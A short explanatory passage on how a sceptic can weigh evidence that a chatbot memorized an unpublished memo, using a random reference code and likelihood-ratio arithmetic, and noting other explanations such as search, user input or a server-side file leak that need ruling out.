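A single detail can persuade a sceptic if it is hard enough to guess. Suppose an unpublished memo carries a random reference code of eight letters and digits, one of about 2.8 trillion possible codes. Suppose also that a chatbot that had memorized the memo would give the code in one answer out of 100. That chatbot would be about 28 billion times as likely to give the correct code as one that was guessing. Someone who put the odds at a billion to one against memorization would, after seeing the correct code, put them at about 28 to one in favour.

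The investigator must first rule out other ways the chatbot could have got the code, such as a search or the user's own messages, and the memo's owner must confirm the code against a dated copy. A server log recording that the chatbot received another customer's file should also persuade a sceptic that the leak was real, although it would show a product fault rather than memorization.

A sceptic will learn nothing from a test if they plan to call every wrong answer an invention and every right answer a coincidence. If the code appears in a clean retest, the developer should search its training data and logs for the memo, and the owner should assume other people can get the text too.
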